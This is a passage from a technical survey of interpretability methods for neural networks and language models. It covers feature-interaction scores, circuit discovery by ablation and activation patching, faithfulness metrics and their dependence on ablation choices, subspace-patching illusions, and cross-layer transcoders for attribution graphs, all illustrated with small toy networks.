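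Tsang and colleagues tested the method on data from ten formulas with known interactions. They measured the AUC, the chance that an interacting pair ranks above one that does not interact. Their method averaged 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a tree-based method that took far longer to run. However, the correct answers came from the formulas, not from the networks trained on their data. On one formula, the method scored 0.98 with a plain network but 0.70 with a network that had separate paths for single-input effects. Those paths had approximated a three-way interaction by three independent parabolas, so the method may have described that network correctly despite the lower score.

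Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations: Axiomatic Feature Interactions for Deep Networks*, use curvature instead. Their method, Integrated Hessians, builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Applying this procedure to its own result gives feature j's share in the score of feature i:

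Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The second derivative measures how feature i's effect changes with feature j, and is taken at the point x′ + αβ(x − x′). A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(kz))/k, which approaches ReLU as k grows.

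The language model DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as a positive review with 98.2% confidence, while a small convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These differences plausibly explain why the two models disagree.

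The scale of these numbers is harder to interpret. On (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), Γ_12 for network A approaches −0.35 as k grows. For network B, the XOR network with hidden units for "only x1 is on" and "only x2 is on", Γ_12 is −k/8, which is −1.25 for k = 10. Its magnitude grows without limit as k grows because the straight path from (0,0) to (1,1) runs along the line where both of the network's ReLUs bend.

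### What should replace a missing feature?

A photograph has no pixel value that means "absent", so every experiment that removes features has to choose a replacement, or baseline. In network A this choice can make the interaction disappear. If a removed input becomes ½, its average over the four usual inputs, the calculation on (1,1) is

0 − ½ − ½ + 1 = 0

instead of −2, although neither the network nor the input has changed. In network B, the same baseline gives −1.

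Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used the average value as the baseline for tables and photographs, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional point clouds. Janizek and colleagues averaged their results over several baselines drawn from the training data, so the result depends less on any one of them. But the average can hide an interaction that is strong for some baselines and absent for others.

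Masked inputs are also often unlike anything in the training data. If an experimenter replaces half the words of a film review with a placeholder, the model's output partly reflects how it handles the placeholders. A dividend for eight features combines 256 outputs, most of them from inputs with several features masked. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that this kind of calculation can amplify small, noisy variations.

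### Are interactions a network's concepts?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims that a few interactions are the symbolic concepts a network encodes. Li and Zhang give the example "he is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" together push the network towards the meaning "beginner". *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) concludes that a set of such concepts can explain a network's inference faithfully and concisely.

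A Harsanyi dividend describes an AND relation, because it takes effect only when every member of the group is present. Some outputs are simpler to describe with OR relations, which take effect when at least one member is present. According to *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), the group splits the output into an AND part and an OR part and chooses the split with the lowest total absolute strength. For network A, AND relations alone give effects of 1, 1 and −2, a total strength of 4. The best split has a total of 2:

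y = (x1 OR x2) − (x1 AND x2)

The formula is short and correct on all four inputs. It is also correct for network B, whose hidden layer cannot represent "both on". A short symbolic formula can therefore reproduce every output of a network and still include a feature that the hidden layer lacks.

Li and Zhang themselves raise the more basic objection that the dividends may be "just a mathematical transformation". There are 2ⁿ ways to keep or remove n features, and the 2ⁿ dividends reproduce the output for each one exactly. Dividends can do this for any function, even a table of random numbers, so the exact match is no evidence for concepts.

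They reply first that the interactions are sparse. They call an interaction salient if its strength exceeds 5% of the strongest one's, and they found only about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. In their point-cloud experiments, objects had 8 to 10 parts, which form 256 to 1,024 groups. Not every function has sparse interactions. In the eight-input XOR on which Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED, a group of k inputs has a dividend of (−2)^(k−1), so all 255 dividends are nonzero and 163 are salient. The experiments with AND-OR relations overstate the sparsity somewhat, because the split was chosen to make the interactions sparse. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, also mention earlier work that used sparsity to choose the baseline.

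Transfer between inputs is stronger evidence, because if the dividends were arbitrary, there would be no reason for the same groups to recur with the same sign. In a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the "motorbike" score on all five motorbikes shown, and the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it. Li and Zhang also describe extreme cases in which networks failed to learn transferable interactions, so a network can fail their test.

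I think the sparsity of the interactions answers the objection that they are meaningless, but it doesn't show that the network encodes them as concepts. Ren and colleagues prove that interactions must be sparse under three conditions, which concern only the network's outputs: very large groups of input features have no effect, the average output rises as less of the input is masked, and confidence does not fall too far under masking. They conclude that sparsity comes from the task, not from the architecture or from sparse hidden features. If sparsity would arise whatever the hidden features were, it can't be evidence about which ones a network has.

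These conditions also don't always hold. Network A breaks the condition about rising outputs, since its average output goes from 0 with no inputs on to 1 with one on, then back to 0. Language models may fit the conditions better. Ren and colleagues found that interactions among many words were usually close to zero in three models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the interactions in its language models were strong.

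### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX uses sparsity to find interactions in long inputs, but it measures them by Fourier coefficients instead of dividends:

F(T) = 2^(−n) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| · f(S)

The Fourier coefficient of a group T is half the difference between the average output when an even number of T's members are present and the average when an odd number are. For the pair in network A, it is ½(0 − 1) = −½. Eight-input XOR has 255 nonzero dividends but only two nonzero Fourier coefficients, which are ½ for the constant term and −½ for the group of all eight inputs. Whether a network's interactions are sparse therefore depends partly on the formula used to describe them, which is another reason not to equate them with the network's own concepts.

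SPEX masks features in patterns that sort the coefficients into a limited number of bins and add up those in each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, most of these will not share a bin with another large one. SPEX then repeats each pattern with selected features switched from present to masked or the reverse. Switching an odd number of a group's members reverses the sign of its coefficient, so the sequence of signs over many repetitions identifies the group. An error-correcting code used in digital communications recovers the group from these signs despite noise. The number of repetitions grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

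Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The features were words in the reviews and in DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. For the reviews, f was the logit for "positive", and for the questions, it measured how likely the model still was to give its original answer. They scored each surrogate by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output.

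| Task | Features per input | Model calls per input | R² of SPEX | R² of the best single-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 35,328–39,168 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 21,504–27,648 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 39,168–43,008 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 16,128–21,504 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
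| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX's main advantage is that it can handle long inputs. On HotpotQA inputs with 16 to 31 sentences, a method that tests every group of up to three sentences scored 0.72 and SPEX scored 0.67, but such exhaustive methods become too slow for longer texts.

Kang and colleagues call R² "faithfulness", but it compares only outputs, so it is closer to fidelity. Each test mask keeps or removes every feature at random, so nearly all test versions of a 256-word review contain between 104 and 152 of its words. A high R² therefore shows that the surrogate predicts the model's output well on reviews with about half their words missing, but it is much weaker evidence that the surrogate does so for small changes to the complete review.

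In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked only which passages were relevant, not how they combine. Agreement with the annotations therefore supports the choice of features more than the relation between them.

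Kang and colleagues also tested a SPEX explanation by changing the input again. They altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and added a sentence saying that pulling the lever might cause physical strain. Asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave many words in the sentence about strain a negative effect, even though that sentence is a reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports the explanation, but most of the model's errors remained.

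*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of model calls to about a tenth. It uses another regularity, which is that when a group of features has a large coefficient, the groups formed by dropping one member usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, this held for over 80% of these smaller groups. ProxySPEX records the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs and fits boosted trees to them, with each decision tree correcting the errors of those before it. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, and about 200 of these are enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

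The inputs were film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned pictures with 60 to 85 patches and words. The models were DistilBERT for the reviews and CLIP, which matches pictures with text, for the captioned pictures. For the question-answering tasks, the main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix names the 3-billion-parameter model that SPEX used, so it is unclear which size produced those results. The tests used between 2n·log2(n) and 8n·log2(n) model calls for n features, or 4,096 to 16,384 for 256 words. Butler and colleagues report an R² roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear surrogate.

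Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that ProxySPEX does less well when large groups of inputs matter but their smaller subsets don't. Eight-input XOR is an extreme case. Fixing any single input leaves the average output unchanged, so a tree has no useful first split. This is probably also why a tree learner never beat chance on XOR when Zilke and colleagues applied it to the inputs and outputs alone.

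Some later work again scores single features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses boosted trees to select important Fourier coefficients and then estimates them by regression. It needs only the coefficients for groups with an odd number of inputs, because the others cancel out of the Shapley value. This makes the calculation more efficient, but it means the −½ for the pair in network A does not affect either input's score.

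### The same interaction in different hidden units

Butler and colleagues say that ProxySPEX shows which combinations of inputs matter, not how the model computes with them. For example, networks A and B both have an interaction of −2 on (1,1), but in A all of it comes from h2, while in B each of the two hidden units contributes −1.

More inputs can distinguish these two networks, because they give different outputs at (½, ½). But that doesn't solve the general problem. Consider network C:

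y = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

Network C gives the same output as network A for every pair of non-negative inputs, so no experiment on such inputs can distinguish the two networks, whatever the baseline. But network C has one unit for "both on" and another for "neither on", and each contributes −1 to the interaction.

The interaction formula isn't restricted to inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the "players" in such a calculation can be neurons or filters. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5,000 random ablation patterns for each group of 96 heads. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers than in earlier ones. Ablation also distinguishes networks A and C, which no change to their inputs could do. On (1,1), removing the "both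 on" unit raises the output from 0 to 2 in A, but only to 1 in C.

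## Circuits found by intervening on hidden units

Changing an activation while a network runs can show whether the network uses it, which recording activations alone can't. Researchers look for the circuit behind a particular behaviour by repeating such interventions on many hidden units. The circuit they find depends partly on the value they substitute for the original activation.

### Ablation and patching on network A

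In network A, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. The table shows what several interventions do to the run on (1,1).

| Intervention | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation of h2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean ablation of h2 | 2 | ¼ | 1.5 |
| Activation patching of h2 from (1,0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Path patching: x1 becomes 0 for h2 only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Path patching: x1 becomes 0 for h1 only | 1 | 1 | −1 |

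Zero ablation sets h2 to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over the four inputs. Activation patching here replaces h2's value with its value on (1,0), which is 0.

Path patching changes the signal along one route and leaves the others unchanged. Setting x1 to 0 along every route raises y by 1. If only h2 receives the change, y rises by 2, and if only h1 receives it, y falls by 1. Path patching thus measures how much each route contributes to the total effect.

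Like the earlier patch from (1,1) into (1,0), patching h2 here creates a state that no input produces, and y = 2 is higher than any real output. The experiment still measures the contribution of h2 correctly, because the output adds the two contributions. In a deeper network, however, a later unit could compute ReLU(y − 1). That unit would be inactive on every real input, but the patch would activate it, and the experimenter would attribute to h2 an effect it never has on those inputs.

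### Two early versions

In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) measured a hidden unit's influence on a class by averaging the gradient of the class's score with respect to that unit over many images. In a 4,096-unit layer of VGG16, they kept only the most influential units for a class, set the others to 0, and used the reduced network as a detector for that class. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaws in their test, and the best reduced network recognised 71%, with no false alarms in either case. When they chose units by average activation instead, the best result was 21%, so strong activation is a poor guide to what a network uses. The best reduced network found five times as many chainsaws as the full network, so it doesn't reproduce the full network's decisions. It shows only that the most influential units carry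 enough information to recognise the class.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, warned that changing activations directly could produce combinations that no input would produce. They therefore trained autoencoders to compress the activations at three or four layers of an image classifier into a small set of concepts, expecting the autoencoders to preserve the correlations between activations. They then intervened on these concepts to fit a causal model linking the input, the concepts and the output.

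An autoencoder would need only one number, s = x1 + x2, to rebuild both hidden units of network A. Lowering s from 2 to 1 puts the network in a natural state, with h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1. But this changes both units at once, so it can't show that h2 subtracts from what h1 adds. To separate the effects of units that always vary together, an experimenter has to put the network in a state it would never enter by itself.

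### A circuit for choosing between two names

The best-known circuit in a language model concerns sentences that introduce two people and then name one of them again. For example, if Mary and John have gone to a store and the text continues "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 sentences they generated from 15 templates, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

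A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. They sort these heads into seven classes.

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | at the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
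| Previous token heads | copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | use this copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | take over if an experimenter ablates the name movers |

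Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence with three unrelated names and patched each head's activation from that run into the original run, but only along the head's direct path to the logits. Patching any of three heads sharply lowered the logit difference, and they called these heads name movers. Patching either of two other heads raised it. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four S-inhibition heads.

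Further experiments tested the heads' roles. If a name mover attended only to a given name, that name would be among its five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Another experiment tested what information the duplicate token and induction heads pass on. Patching their outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while patching from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8%. These heads therefore pass on mainly the repeated name's position rather than its identity. Ablating whole heads wouldn't provide this evidence about how the features combine.

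Wang and colleagues also checked the circuit as a whole. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and let F(C) be the average logit difference of the circuit alone, when every other head's output is replaced with its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | gap between F(M) and F(C) | 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the difference |
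| Completeness | gap after removing the same heads K from the model and the circuit | small for most choices of K, but up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | effect of removing one head, after removing a suitable set of others | at least 1% of F(M) for every head |

The completeness test is the hardest to pass. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt both equally. This held when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps between the circuit and the model as large as 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing something the model relies on when certain heads are removed.

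Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would have led to a worse one. A simpler version without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, but removing classes of heads showed that the simpler version was less complete.

The circuit also covers only part of the computation, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP intact. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the block of neurons that follows the attention heads in each layer. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little damage, but ablating all of them together made the model fail, so the 26 heads cannot perform the task on their own.

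Wang and colleagues did predict a mistake from the circuit. Since the model identifies the subject by its repetition, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift, and similar sentences in other prompts. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The researchers concede that a person might have thought of this trick without the circuit, but it still tests the circuit on inputs that played no part in finding it.

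### Backup units

Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. This ablation alone would make the heads that normally supply the answer look almost irrelevant.

For example, if y = min(1, u1 + u2) and both units have activation 1, ablating either one leaves y at 1, while ablating both lowers it to 0. Someone who ablated only one unit at a time could conclude that neither matters. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 small has backups because its training switched off random parts of the model, which rewards redundancy, but they did not test this. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that backup behaviour can also hide effects in large language models.

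Path patching avoids much of the problem because it measures a head's direct contribution while keeping the later heads as they were, so their response to the loss can't hide that contribution. Its result can differ from the ablation result without either being wrong, because path patching describes the head's role in the normal run and ablation describes what happens when the head is missing.

### Automating the search

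Finding a circuit by hand takes a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this process with an algorithm called ACDC. The user supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, matching corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. Working backward from the output to the input, ACDC replaces the signal on each connection in turn with its value from the corrupted prompt. It then uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than τ, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

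One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. An earlier manual study had also found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in that study's circuit. This shows that ACDC can reproduce the work of human researchers, but it is weaker evidence that ACDC finds the true mechanism, since the manual circuit might be incomplete.

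Conmy and colleagues also report that ACDC is not robust. On two tiny models built to carry out known algorithms, it did poorly with corrupted inputs but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced signals with zeros. In another case, the result depended on the order in which it tested connections.

Even an automated search is slow if every test needs another run of the model. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead:

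effect ≈ gradient × (patched activation − original activation)

The gradient measures how quickly the output changes as the activation changes. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every unit (Marks, Rager and colleagues, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024).

The estimate is exact only if the output changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Take the sum s = x1 + x2 in network A. On (1,1), s is 2 and the gradient of y is −1. Patching in the value 0 from (0,0) changes s by −2, so the estimated effect is +2. The true effect is 0, since the network outputs 0 on both inputs. The estimate is wrong because h2 stops falling once s drops to 1, which the gradient at s = 2 doesn't reflect. A version that takes more compute averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. In this example, the gradient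 is −1 for half the distance and +1 for the other half, so the average is 0 and the estimate is correct. Marks and colleagues used ten such points because the simple estimate, although accurate elsewhere, was too low in the earliest layers of their model.

### Sparse feature circuits

An attention head can do several things, so a circuit made of heads may still be hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They treated each SAE's features as units of the model, and added an error term for the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct. They then used gradients to estimate the effects of features and connections, and selected those with the largest effects.

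Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else mean-ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Averaged over four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while neurons needed a circuit of about 1,500 to reach half.

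The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because one error term can contain a lot of unexplained information. Removing the error terms from the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues interpreted one circuit in detail, an 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". One pathway detects the subject's number and promotes matching verbs, and another carries the number past the end of the clause about the managers. This is a plausible account of grammar, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance.

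A second experiment tested whether people could use the features' labels to predict what removing the features would do. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The classifier's circuit had 67 features. The researchers examined the texts that activated each feature and the words whose probability it affected, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. They ablated these 55 and tested the classifier on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

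| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would agree with it 50% of the time. Removing the features brought agreement close to 50% without using any balanced training data. Removing neurons worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them.

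This is good evidence for the labels, since people chose the features by what they appeared to mean and the classifier then changed as predicted. It isn't evidence for the connections in the circuit, because the procedure needs only a list of features and would have worked just as well if every connection between them were wrong.

### Circuits made of neurons

The comparison with neurons depends on which numbers in the MLP are treated as neurons. An MLP first computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a set of weights to produce the output it adds to the residual stream. A single active neuron can change every number in that output. Earlier circuit studies treated the output numbers as neurons. Arora and colleagues, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, used the activations before they are multiplied by the weights.

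They repeated the subject-verb test on Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M. For each kind of sentence, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the subject's number, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness by ablating the circuit itself and checking how much of the preference for the correct verb survived. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for this second measure. (The name is the same as in the test of the 26 heads, but the calculation is simpler.)

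With the averaged-gradient method that Marks and colleagues used, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP, a different way of estimating effects, eliminated this difference in size. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures.

RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, the ratio of the step's output to its input on the current text. The model's output doesn't change, but the gradients become steadier, and one backward pass replaces ten. Llama's neurons multiply two numbers together, so multiplying each number by its gradient counts the product twice. If the numbers are 3 and 4, this credits each with 12, or 24 in total, although the product is only 12. RelP therefore halves these gradients.

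Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama when they selected neurons without paired sentences. These results undercut a main argument for SAEs, that circuits of neurons are too large. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts. But circuits of sparse features and circuits of neurons passed the same test at similar sizes, so a small, faithful circuit is not necessarily the only one, and we can't use the test to decide which units better describe the model's reasoning.

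Two hundred neurons is also surprisingly few, given that inneratom-ai counted between 14,000 and 286,000 at work on a single token in the Gemma 3 models. Much of the difference comes from the task. Mean ablation keeps every other neuron at its average over similar sentences. This preserves the information those sentences share, such as that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons explain only how the model chooses between singular and plural.

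The connections are harder to summarise. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections in each example, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for a person to read. They acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many to interpret easily, and suggest grouping them.

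They tried this on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five groups, this changed the model's first choice in line with the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the first choice.

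This supports the idea that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and chose a separate multiplier for each group, so the experiment doesn't show what the other 234 contribute. In a more systematic test on 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state in most cases. That neuron evidently has a consistent role, although its automatic description mentions only the word "is" in connection with state capitals.

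### Scores that depend on the ablation

These circuits all have faithfulness scores, which can change completely depending on the choice of ablation. For example, to test the claim that h1 alone explains why network A outputs 1 on (1,0), we keep h1 and replace h2.

| Replacement for h2 | y | Share of the original output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Its average, ¼ | 0.5 | 50% |
| Its value on (1,1), which is 1 | −1 | −100% |

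The formula used by Marks and colleagues gives yet another score when ablated units are set to their averages, because it subtracts the output with every unit ablated. The average of h1 is 1, so ablating both units also gives 0.5, and the score is (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the same problem affects published circuits in language models. They identify six choices that an experimenter has to make:

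- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole units, single connections or complete paths
- what value to insert
- whether to ablate at every word or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described a circuit of specific connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, so a head in the circuit could still send information along connections outside it. Restoring the circuit's activations in a corrupted run has a similar weakness, since the restored information can also spread through those outside connections.

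Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In the example with Mary and John, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names removes the information about which name is repeated, but not that a name should come next. The 87% score therefore applies to the choice between the names. If the average were taken over ordinary text, the circuit would also have to account for why the model predicts a name at all.

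This makes a faithfulness score nearly uninterpretable unless the ablation is reported with it, but it doesn't make circuits arbitrary. Researchers can state the comparison that the circuit is meant to explain and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. Arora and colleagues did part of this when they replaced mean ablation with zero ablation for their unpaired sentences. MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still did better than averaged gradients.

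### Directions that only seem to carry a feature

A feature may lie along a direction that mixes several neurons, so researchers also patch single directions. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on inputs A and B extend along it, the patched activation is

activation on B + (p_A − p_B)·v

Some methods search for a direction that, when patched, changes the output in the desired way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't use.

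Adding two units to network A illustrates this. Let h3 = ReLU(x1), with an output weight of 0, so that it carries information about x1 but has no effect on the output. Let h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 5), with an output weight of 1, so that it could affect the output but is inactive on all four inputs. Patching along the direction that weights h3 and h4 equally, from (1,0) into (0,0), adds ½ to each unit and raises y from 0 to ½, towards its value on (1,0). This happens because the patch uses the information in h3 to activate h4, which normally does nothing, but it makes the direction seem to carry "x1 is on" to the output. Copying both units completely from (1,0) would leave y unchanged.

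Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, in an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Patching it made the model behave as if the names had been swapped. They argue that most MLPs between two parts of a circuit will contain directions like this. Hase and colleagues had observed that editing a layer's weights can change a fact the model outputs even if the layer doesn't seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the edit may activate a dormant route.

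Wu and colleagues, who had used such searches themselves, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include explanations that researchers would want to accept. Network A without the extra units is an example. Its output is 0 on both (0,0) and (1,1) because the contributions of h1 and h2 cancel. Between these two inputs, the combined change in the hidden units has no effect on the output, and the direction that does affect the output has the same value on both. Yet patching h1 from (1,1) into (0,0) raises y to 2. This is an illusion under the definition, although h1 carries information that the network uses.

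Makelov and colleagues recognise that a real cancellation would look the same, but think it implausible that so many layers would contain one. Testing more inputs can help distinguish the two. On (1,0), h1 is active without h2 and determines the output, while h4 stays inactive on all four inputs. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small for the names' positions, and further experiments on how the model produces and uses this information supported the patching result.

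## Attribution graphs of single answers from language models

An attribution graph describes the computation behind a single output on a single prompt. Circuit searches usually average over many similar sentences, so they don't show how a model produced one particular answer. The graph's nodes are mostly sparse features, and researchers calculate its edges from the model's weights and activations instead of finding them by trial ablations. The graph is a hypothesis, which they test by changing some of the features in the original model and checking whether the other features and the answer respond as predicted. The best-known case studies come from two companion papers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in March 2025.

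### Replacing the MLPs

The first paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), sets out the method, which needs features whose direct effects on one another add up. Sparse autoencoder features don't meet this requirement, because MLP neurons lie between the features of one layer and those of the next, and these neurons respond nonlinearly to their inputs. A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few sparse features.

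Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, the feature activations a_l and the predicted MLP output ŷ_l are

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l · x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{k≤l} W_dec,k→l · a_k

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to 0. Training minimises the squared error of the predicted outputs, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

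Attribution graphs are shorter when features can write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several layers, reduced the chain to features in layer 1. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the shorter graph did not. If the model really works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read because it misrepresents the model's steps.

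Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token. Its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's transcoder.

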